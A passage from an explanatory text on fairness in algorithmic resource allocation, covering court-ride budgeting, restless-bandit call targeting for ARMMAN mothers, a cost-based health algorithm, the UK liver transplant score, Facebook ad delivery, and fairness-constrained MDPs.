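A lender refuses a low scorer because it expects to lose money on the loan, but the distant clients miss out only because nearby clients are cheaper to serve. Both groups would gain exactly as much from a ride. Whether distant clients get anything depends on how many nearby clients need rides. A second 100 dollars would all go to distant clients if only 20 nearby clients need rides, but none of it would if 40 do.

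### Rides to court in Santa Clara County

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem with records from the public defender's office of Santa Clara County, California. There, as elsewhere in the United States, a client who misses a court date risks an arrest warrant and possibly weeks or months in jail. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the main courthouse than its white residents do.

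The data covered 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019. The researchers used the first two years to predict how likely each client with a 2019 court date was to appear without help. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got a ride would appear. With an $80,000 budget, ranking clients by benefit per dollar would mean spending an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38, or 27 per cent less, on each Vietnamese client.

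The ride programme was hypothetical, and the analysis assumed that every client given a ride would attend court. Under that assumption, the benefit of a ride equals the client's chance of missing court without one, so the ranking favours people who are likely to miss it, some of whom might not take the ride. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite earlier evidence that untargeted rides may not improve average attendance. Their prediction model also used race, so the spending gap may reflect differences in predicted attendance as well as distance.

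The researchers surveyed 136 Americans, matched to the census on sex, age and ethnicity, to find out how many court appearances people would give up for a more even distribution of rides. Respondents imagined a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents lived farther from the court. They then chose how to divide the rides, using a graphic that showed how many people would appear under each option. About half saw the options in ascending order and the rest in descending order, because people tend to favour whatever they see first.

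The vast majority of respondents accepted fewer appearances in exchange for more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. The survey was small and used a hypothetical scenario. It also described the disadvantaged group by race, and people might answer differently if it were described only by distance or income.

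An agency can add such a preference to its objective:

$$U(\pi) = \text{appearances per client} - \lambda \sum_g \big|\text{spending per client in group } g - \text{average spending}\big|.$$

The number λ sets how many appearances the agency will give up to make spending more equal. If λ is 0.004, the agency treats a one-dollar deviation in one group's spending as equivalent to losing four appearances per 1,000 clients. Officials can choose λ directly, or they can compare possible results, as the survey respondents did, and have an analyst find the value that fits their choices.

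A new programme also has to learn which clients its help affects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients, each of whom could get a ride, a public transport voucher or nothing, with an average budget of $5 per client. After each client, their method updates its estimates and recalculates the best policy. They tested it with an exploration bonus (UCB) and with Thompson sampling, which chooses each action using a random draw from the plausible estimates.

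Over 2,000 simulations, both versions produced much better results for the participants than a randomised trial did, and at any point had learned a better policy for future use. A full randomised trial also led to a nearly optimal policy, but many participants got the wrong kind of help during it. Ending the trial early spared some of them but left the agency with a worse policy.

The gap between groups shrank but did not close. With UCB, average spending on Vietnamese clients was $1.64 when the objective counted only appearances and $2.79 when it also penalised unequal spending (λ = 0.004). With Thompson sampling, it rose from $2.81 to $3.79. Switching from UCB to Thompson sampling raised spending on Vietnamese clients about as much as adding the penalty did.

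### Helping the same people week after week

Many agencies serve the same people repeatedly, and those people's needs change in the meantime. A restless bandit models this situation by representing each person as a small Markov decision process with a state, such as "taking the medicine" or "not taking it". The agency can help only K people in each period. The model is called "restless" because people's states can change even when the agency does nothing.

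Finding the best policy exactly is intractable for large numbers of people, so agencies commonly use a ranking called the Whittle index, after the mathematician Peter Whittle. Imagine that the agency received a payment λ each time it left a person alone. The index for a person in state s is the smallest payment that would make helping and not helping equally attractive:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{leave alone}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{help})\},$$

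where Q is the expected return when that payment is included. The agency helps the K people with the highest indices. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, describe the index as a measure of long-term budget efficiency, which makes it the equivalent of benefit per dollar for people whose circumstances change.

Take a health programme that sends women recorded messages and can telephone a few who have stopped listening. The reward is 1 for each woman who listens in a given week. Let p₀ be the chance that a woman who has stopped will resume without a call, δ the amount a call adds to that chance, and p₁ the chance that a listener keeps listening. If calls make no difference to women who are already listening, the index for a woman who has stopped works out as

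$$W = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma\,(p_1-p_0)}.$$

The table uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| Woman | Resumes without a call | Resumes with a call | Keeps listening | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

D ranks last because she will probably resume on her own. C responds to a call as well as A does, but she soon stops again, perhaps because she shares a phone with her husband. A programme that looked only one week ahead would rank A and C equally. One that looked further ahead would rank C below B, so a longer horizon disadvantages the woman with the least stable circumstances, although looking ahead helped low scorers in the lending example.

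A small difference in the index can exclude a whole group. Suppose there are 1,000 women like A, 1,000 like B, and 100 calls a week. Without calls, half of each group would be listening in the long run. Under the index, every call goes to the women like A, and 70 per cent of them end up listening. In a typical week the other 300 are still not listening, which is enough to use up all 100 calls, so the women like B never get one and half of them continue to miss the messages.

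If the programme split the calls equally, 60 per cent of the first group and 57.5 per cent of the second would listen. The total would fall from 1,200 to 1,175, a loss of 2 per cent of all listeners, or one eighth of the 200 that the calls had added.

### ARMMAN's calls to mothers

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, runs a programme much like this one. It sends pregnant women and new mothers weekly recorded health messages, and about 90 per cent of the recipients live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can telephone only a small share of the women to encourage them to keep listening. Since April 2022, a system called SAHELI has used a restless bandit to choose whom they call, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. *Decisions and Deployment*, by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), reviews the project's five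 years.

The system counts a mother as engaged if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds during the week, and its reward is the number of engaged mothers. It uses the details a new mother gave at registration, including her income, her education and whether she owns the phone, to predict how she will respond to a call. These details therefore influence who gets a call, even though they are not part of the objective.

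Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested an early version on 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. They randomly divided them into three groups. In one, health workers called about 225 mothers a week, selected using the index. In another, health workers made the same number of calls in order of enrolment (round robin). The third group got no additional calls.

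Engagement usually declines over time, so the researchers measured how much of the decline each method prevented. The group without additional calls had 1,944 cumulative engagement drops over the weeks. The index prevented 622 of them, or 32 per cent, while round robin prevented 101, an effect that could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two methods was less certain (p = 0.098).

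The index achieved this by being selective. The researchers had sorted mothers into 40 clusters by listening pattern. The index chose mothers from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second, whereas round robin reached 20. All of the index's first-week calls went to mothers who were not engaged, compared with 64 per cent of the round-robin calls.

### Who gets no calls?

Killian and colleagues warn that a person who would benefit from help but ranks slightly lower than others "may never receive budget." They simulated a maternal health programme that could help 60 of 200 women each period. The women were in three groups that differed in how strongly they responded to help. Policies that also took account of how each group fared made outcomes two to four times more equal than the index policy did, while reducing the reward by at most 15 per cent.

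They also found that sharing more equally reduces the total reward more in some settings than in others. In a model of diabetes care where the reward was healthy blood sugar, the more equal policies had almost the same total reward as the index. In an artificial example where two groups hardly responded to help, a policy that always put the worst-off group first wasted much of its budget on those groups.

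ARMMAN's own data show that the index can miss higher-risk mothers. The organisation gives each mother a risk score from 0 to 3, with one point each for having no schooling beyond the ninth year, having a household income of up to 10,000 rupees, and not owning her phone (*Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*, 2024). In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) studied the records of 2,127 mothers in Mumbai from a 2021 deployment. A large share of the calls had gone to mothers with scores of 0 or 1, whom ARMMAN's staff considered poor targets because these mothers had other sources of help.

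Removing the agent's incentive to call low-risk mothers, the obvious fix, still left out most high-risk mothers. In a simulation, Jain and colleagues gave the agent the same reward for a low-risk mother whether or not she listened, so it had nothing to gain by calling her. The agent still received the original reward of 1 when a high-risk mother listened. Yet 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever getting a call, even though 71 calls a week for ten weeks were enough to reach each of them once. The agent still ranked high-risk mothers against each other and kept calling the same ones.

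Their own method learns a separate reward for each mother from instructions such as "move calls from low-risk to high-risk mothers". It left only seven of the 597 mothers with no chance of a call. Listening rose among high-risk mothers and fell among some of the others. These results also come from simulations, and the system was not yet in use.

The index can overlook people who could be helped without lowering the total. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) compared the Whittle index with a ranking that does not assume that a mother's future depends only on her present state. On data from 2,252 ARMMAN mothers, with about 45 calls a week, the Whittle index reached 30.4 per cent of those at high risk of dropping out, while the alternative reached 71.6 per cent and led to 3,736 more messages heard. In this case, the mothers at risk had missed out because of a poor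 model.

Some exclusions are impossible to check because the data are missing. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, so its researchers use education and income as markers of disadvantage (*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2022). Kilkari, another Indian programme of recorded health messages, has no demographic data. *Bayesian Collaborative Bandits with Thompson Sampling for Improved Outreach in Maternal Health* (2024) cites evidence that Kilkari's more marginalised users benefit from more repeat calls. A system that penalised each call attempt could therefore rank these users lower without anyone noticing.

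### Results from the latest trial

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether calls improve health, rather than whether they increase listening, in a randomised trial with 34,453 mothers who had registered in late 2023. Before the index ranked anyone, ARMMAN excluded mothers who had not answered at least one message in the previous four weeks, since an answer showed that the number still worked. This left 19,970 mothers, so no ranking could select the women who had lost touch with the programme completely.

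Another rule spread the calls more widely by limiting each mother to one, because ARMMAN discourages repeated calls to women whose listening does not change. The agent therefore could not keep returning to the same candidates week after week, the way it did in Jain and colleagues' simulation.

Listening rose by 3.6 per cent among the mothers chosen for a call and fell by 8.5 per cent among comparable mothers in the control group. In the first two of the trial's three cohorts, 30.6 per cent of the mothers who had received a call were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4 per cent of the controls. For iron, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference by the usual standard (p = 0.098). More of the mothers who had received a call than of the controls also gave an acceptable answer when asked their baby's birth weight.

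The evidence for better health behaviour is encouraging but limited. The survey had more than 20 questions and most showed no clear effect, so one of the positive results could be a coincidence. The third cohort, whose mothers were already listening more, showed no significant effect. Of the mothers who were called, the comparison included only those who picked up the phone, and the researchers could not select the controls in the same way.

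The trial compared calls with no calls, so it cannot show whether calling different mothers would have done more good. Verma and colleagues' review, which covers this trial and the earlier ones, does not break down the benefits by income, education or risk score.

### The case for serving from the top

The argument for the greedy rule is that, if its estimates are right, any other way of spending the same money achieves less in total. This is exact when each person's share of the budget is small; otherwise, a little money may be left over at the end. Paying for one distant client's ride to court, for example, means that four nearby clients go without one, and they too are poor enough to need a public defender. ARMMAN's field study is a stronger example, since calling mothers in order of enrolment had almost no measurable effect.

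However, round robin is a weak baseline, because more than a third of its first-week calls went to mothers who were already engaged. A programme can skip those mothers and still divide its calls more evenly among the rest. In the example with women like A and B, an equal split kept seven eighths of the gain.

The defence also depends on the accuracy of the estimates. In another ARMMAN trial, described by Verma and colleagues, two versions of the index were each used to choose 300 of 3,000 mothers to call each week for six weeks. One version's model was trained to predict mothers' behaviour accurately, and the other's to produce good choices. The first prevented 10 per cent of engagement drops and the second 31 per cent. An agency that used the first version and rejected every alternative as wasteful would have been defending a total far below what was possible.

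Even with perfect estimates, "the most good in total" depends on what counts as good. An objective that adds up appearances treats every missed court date as equally harmful. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest giving more weight to clients who often encounter the police, because an open warrant is more likely to land them in jail. ARMMAN's staff similarly thought that a high-risk mother had more to gain from the messages. The greedy rule can use such weights and will then choose different people. (Benefits that the agency measures wrongly are a further problem.)

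The calculation also usually counts only the effect on the person who gets the help. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) models a college that fills a fixed number of places, aiming for as many successful students as possible. Social bias reduces the disadvantaged group's chances of success, and admissions can change that bias. In one version, admitting more students from the group provides role models and weakens the bias. In another, the bias depends on how well those students do, so admitting weaker candidates can reinforce a stereotype.

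As in the lending examples, planning further ahead made the policy fairer without any fairness requirement. A greedy rule that counts only this year's graduates would miss the long-run gain. But the college must know which kind of bias it faces, because preferential treatment works differently for each kind.

The budget and the costs can also be changed. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) found that the Whittle index treated two classes of users unequally when scheduling jobs with deadlines, and that the conflict between fairness and profit shrank as capacity grew. With rides to court, a cheaper service could have the same effect. If four distant clients shared one 20-dollar car, each client's ride would cost 5 dollars, and they would rank equally with clients who live nearby.

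## What happens when the reward measures the wrong thing?

A health system cannot directly observe how much a patient would gain from extra care, and an advertising platform cannot directly observe how much a job advert would matter to its reader. Designers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, such as medical spending or clicks. If the proxy understates one group's need or benefit, an agent that maximises it will underserve that group.

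*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias, where a biased proxy replaces "the ideal prediction target".

### Why better predictions do not help

Suppose a clinic offers extra nursing to every patient it expects to cost at least $8,000 next year, assuming that expensive patients are the sickest. In group A, each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year. Members of group B find it harder to get to a doctor, so each illness leads to only $1,500. A patient from A therefore qualifies with four illnesses, while a patient from B needs six, because five cost only $7,500.

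More generally, if the record shows an amount k for each unit of need in group g, a cutoff of c on the record is really a cutoff on need of

$$\text{need} \ge \frac{c}{k_g},$$

so the group with the lower k faces the stricter standard.

The table shows the share of patients who qualify under a perfect forecast of costs and under a crude one that is $1,000 too high half the time and $1,000 too low the other half.

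| Patient | Crude forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, four illnesses | 50% | 100% |
| Group B, four illnesses | 0% | 0% |
| Group A, five illnesses | 100% | 100% |
| Group B, five illnesses | 50% | 0% |

Among equally sick patients, the gap between the groups is 50 points under the crude forecast and 100 points under the perfect one, because errors in the crude forecast let in some patients from B.

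Remedies that work for a lender with poor information fail here. Trial loans can show a lender that it has underestimated a group, but this clinic's cost forecasts are already accurate. A patient from B with five illnesses costs $7,500, as predicted. Hiding the patient's group doesn't help much either, because the forecast still uses past spending, which has the same distortion.

Two of the systems described below, an American care management algorithm and a British liver score, are predictive scores, not reinforcement learners. Each calculates a number for every patient, and the institution prioritises the patients with the highest numbers. A reward-maximising agent would do the same if the number were its reward and each decision were independent of the others. A reinforcement learner would maximise the same number across many decisions, so an error in the number would matter at least as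 much.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools.

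The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much their care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores automatically became candidates for the programme. For others above the 55th percentile, the system prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

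Outside researchers seldom see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, scores and objective. They also had health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients, so they could compare each score with how sick the patient was and how much the patient's care later cost.

Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted cost, its own target, equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

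Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get care because of transport, working hours or child care, even when they have insurance. They also suggest that Black patients may receive less care because of distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat them.

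### How much would a better target change?

To estimate how many people the algorithm had passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent shows the size of the disparity, but a hospital could not expect to reach it with a better model, because the swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. A second experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, without using race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

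| Model predicts | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Avoidable costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays, which care management mainly aims to prevent. When patients were selected by predicted illness instead of predicted total cost, the proportion who were Black nearly doubled, yet the selected patients accounted for almost as much avoidable cost.

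The middle row matters most for a decision-maker that cares only about money. To save as much as possible, a health system should have predicted avoidable cost instead of the usual target. Doing so would also have raised the Black share by about half. A lender with a break-even cutoff, by contrast, has to give up profit to narrow the gap.

A count of illnesses is still a proxy for health needs, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients are more likely to have illnesses that go undiagnosed, even this target understates their needs.

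Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients among those the hospital enrolled, which was 19.2 per cent. The share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses.

The unequal spending came before the algorithm, and the claims data recorded it accurately. The objective turned this difference in past care into a difference in future care. The choice of objective was understandable because insurers already have good data on costs, and the programmes exist partly to reduce them. It was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

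After their audit, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

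### A liver score that stops counting after five years

A proxy that measures the right thing can still mislead if it measures it for too short a time. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how, until 2018, the United Kingdom offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its patients according to need. A national scheme then took over for livers from donors who die of brain injury, which make up about half of all donated livers.

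According to the charity British Liver Trust, the health service considered giving priority to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest with the new liver, or to those who would gain the most life from the transplant. It chose the last. In its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, says it expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

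For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every suitable patient, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The score amounts to

$$\text{score} = \int_0^{5\ \text{years}} \big[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\big]\,dt,$$

where S₁(t) and S₀(t) are the predicted chances of being alive at time t with and without the transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

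In reinforcement learning terms, this is a return with a reward of 1 for each unit of time alive and a five-year horizon. The horizon can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose a younger patient would live two years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live one year without and 15 with.

| Gain from the transplant | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
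| Years over a whole lifetime | 28 | 14 |
| Years within the first five | 3 | 4 |
| Discounted years, γ = 0.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Discounted years, γ = 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The younger patient stands to gain twice as many years, but the five-year score ranks the older patient first. A discount factor can produce the same ranking without any cap. At γ = 0.9 the younger patient ranks first, but at γ = 0.8 the older patient does. In a case like this, the discount factor, which engineers often treat as a technical setting, determines who gets the liver.

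### What happened to younger patients

In a study published in 2024, researchers calculated scores for patients with chronic liver disease at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were as ill by the standard measures as those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 days for the younger group.

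Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the predictions were nearly identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most recipients survive for five years, so the cap makes survival with a new liver look about the same for everyone. The score then mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant.

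These were modelled scores, not a record of who received livers, but waiting times show a similar pattern. Before the new scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Under the scheme, the gap grew to 156 days. Some of the gap therefore predates the score, and the switch from regional to national offering may explain part of the increase.

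Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejects similar claims about people under 40. In a statement that Narayanan and colleagues quote, it said that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures show that a young patient can get a liver through the score, but not whether young patients get as many as they would if the score counted more than five years of survival.

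The health service's main defence is that the scheme saves lives. Its chief nurse for transplantation, Olive McGowan, told BBC News that the service must prevent patients from dying on the waiting list. Monitoring data for the first two years show a significant fall in deaths on the list and no drop in survival after transplant.

Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. This share was 10 to 11 per cent before the change and ranged from 6 to 12 per cent in the years since, a period that includes the disruption of the pandemic.

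If the goal is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, a score that favours whoever would die soonest is a reasonable proxy, even though it makes younger patients wait longer. But the scheme was also meant to increase the years of life gained, and a score that stops at five years cannot be used to tell whether it has done so. The dispute over age is largely about which of the two goals should come first. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

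### The cap, the data and the redesign

Narayanan and colleagues found that a patient group had warned the health service in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap underestimated what younger patients would gain. The designers chose a five-year cap for the objective because data for that period were readily available and data for longer periods were not.

The statistical model also wrongly predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise similar patients without cancer, and for the first three years cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues think the error probably arose because the designers built separate models for the two groups from different sources of data. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Attia,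 Rowe and Harrison (2023) argued for greater transparency. The health service had updated the model's estimates in October 2022, but it kept the five-year limit, so the target was still too short.

Younger patients are harmed by accurate predictions of a misleading target, so removing age from the score might help them even though it would make the predictions less accurate. Narayanan and colleagues dislike this option and prefer to collect better data, or to require that the ages of recipients roughly match what society considers fair.

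Patients had their say when the health service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for a review of the weight given to age and for publication of the calculation after independent experts had checked it. (NLOS stands for National Liver Offering Scheme, and PSC for primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.)

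PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply of September 2025, shows that the draft recommendations largely met these requests. The draft proposed that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a right of appeal, a tool for calculating scores, and a score based on need that takes account of quality of life. The charity supported these proposals but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

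It also asked the health service to keep, for now, the part of the old system that sends livers from donors whose hearts have stopped to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Some doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. Local discretion seems to have helped these patients more than it helped Black patients in the American hospital, perhaps because the transplant doctors controlled a separate supply of livers and did not have to use the score.

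NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), covering December 2025 and January 2026, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who signed the letter to *The Lancet*, would help lead its implementation. The scheme's replacement therefore still had to be built at the start of 2026.

### Who sees an advert on Facebook?

Advertisers on Facebook choose which users are eligible to see an advert, and the platform decides which of those users see it. Each time the platform has space to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts that user is eligible to see. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on relevance, the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. The platform therefore uses clicks and similar responses as a proxy for how much an advert is worth to the person who sees it.

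An auction can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into the total exclusion of a group. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on a job advert, and the platform predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women will click. Showing the advert is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. If a rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for everybody, the job advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so no woman sees it, even though three women would have clicked for every four men.

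In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought adverts to find out whether anything like this happened on the real platform, which was previously unknown. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, which users saw millions of times. In each comparison they kept the target audience the same and changed one thing, such as the budget or the picture, so their own targeting could not explain any difference in who saw the adverts.

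When only the budget changed, the audience for identical adverts went from more than 55 per cent male on a very low budget to less than 45 per cent male on a high one. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so a small budget buys more views among men than among women. The effect doesn't require any prediction about relevance, and it follows the same logic as ranking people by benefit per dollar.

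An advert's content mattered far more. An advert about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 per cent male, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90 per cent female. The picture could outweigh the text. An advert with text aimed at men and a picture aimed at women went mainly to women.

Ali and colleagues tested whether users caused this by responding differently once they saw the adverts. They used pictures that were more than 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. The adverts still reached different audiences depending on the hidden picture. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so the platform must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

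The researchers then ran real job and housing adverts, with the platform set to maximise clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for jobs in the timber industry, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for jobs with taxi companies. For housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from about 51 to more than 72 per cent.

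Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of their audience, so Ali and colleagues had to estimate it. They caution that their results describe their own adverts, not housing or job adverts in general. Even so, the experiments establish that the delivery system can skew an audience independently of the advertiser's targeting. Facebook had argued that the US housing department, which was suing it, had no evidence of this.

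Several causes combine to determine who sees an ad. Rival advertisers set the price of reaching each group, the advertiser chooses the picture, and the platform learns from past users' clicks, including whatever stereotypes shaped them. When the platform maximises clicks, these differences affect who is shown a job or a home. This also limits what a ban on targeting can achieve. Facebook had already agreed to stop advertisers from selecting housing, job and credit audiences by age or gender, but an auction that maximises clicks can produce a lopsided audience even when the targeting is even.

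### A controller for housing adverts

In June 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US Justice Department lawsuit that accused it of breaking the Fair Housing Act. The settlement covered the delivery of adverts as well as their targeting. Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who saw it, with court oversight until June 2026.

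Meta's Variance Reduction System starts after an advert has reached a certain number of people. It compares the make-up of that audience, by sex and estimated race, with that of everyone eligible to see the advert. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then adjusts the advert's bids as the campaign continues, to bring the two closer together. In the example above, raising the job advert's bid for women by just over 20 per cent would be enough to beat the rival advert. The real controller uses totals for the whole audience and does not receive the sex or race of individual users.

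This approach leaves the click prediction unchanged and adds a second target, which is also a proxy. The system has to infer race, and it measures views rather than whether anyone found a home. It also compares the people who see the advert with the eligible audience, so if an advertiser's choice of area excludes most Black residents, the controller can match the eligible audience perfectly and still show the advert to hardly any of them.

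## How can a fairness requirement be built into the agent's training?

Meta's controller corrects an advert's audience after the platform has predicted who will click. A designer can instead build the fairness requirement into training, so that the agent looks for the highest return among the policies that meet the requirement. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process.

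### A linear programme with one more condition

Wen and colleagues solve small versions of the problem exactly with a linear programme, in which the objective and every condition are weighted sums of the unknowns. Their unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted share of all decisions in which an applicant is in state s and the bank takes action a. The bank maximises

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

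where R is its reward, subject to a condition for every state s′:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,D(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here D is the share of applicants who start in a state and P is the probability of moving from one state to another. The condition requires that every applicant in a state either started there or moved there, so the bank cannot count profits from high scorers without first making the loans that raise people's scores.

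Fairness adds one more line for each group z:

$$\frac{1}{p_z}\sum_{s\in z}\sum_a x(s,a)\,\rho(s,a) = c,$$

where p is the group's share of applicants and ρ is the individual outcome. The left side is the group's average outcome. Both groups have the same c on the right, so their averages must be equal, but the programme can choose the level. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s then gives the probability with which the bank should take action a there.

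The solution is exactly optimal, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method requires that the number of states is finite, the bank knows the probabilities of moving between them, and group membership never changes.

Some fairness requirements are impossible to meet. If ρ were the applicant's credit score, for example, there might be no lending policy that equalised the two averages. But a fair policy always exists when ρ depends only on the action, such as when ρ counts loan offers, because the bank can give everyone the same chance of a loan.

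### Why the best fair policy may need a lottery

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Wen and colleagues prove that when policies must also satisfy demographic parity, there may be no optimal policy of this kind.

Imagine two groups of equal size, where a lender earns 7 by approving a high scorer and loses 8 by approving a low scorer. High scorers make up 70 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority. Without lotteries, the lender can approve 0, 30, 70 or 100 per cent of the majority, and 0, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the minority. The approval rates match only if it approves nobody, which earns nothing, or everybody, which earns 0.25 per applicant on average.

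With a lottery, the lender can approve all the minority's high scorers and four in seven of the majority's. Both groups then have a selection rate of 40 per cent, and the lender makes a profit of 2.80 per applicant. Without the parity requirement it would make 3.85, so parity reduces profit by 27 per cent with a lottery and by 94 per cent without one.

The lottery is still hard to defend to the people who lose it. It refuses three in seven of the majority's high scorers, and nobody in the minority gains a loan as a result. The randomness is limited, however, because adding one equation to a linear programme requires a lottery in at most one state. If scores are finely graded, that state may contain very few people.

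### What parity cost a simulated bank

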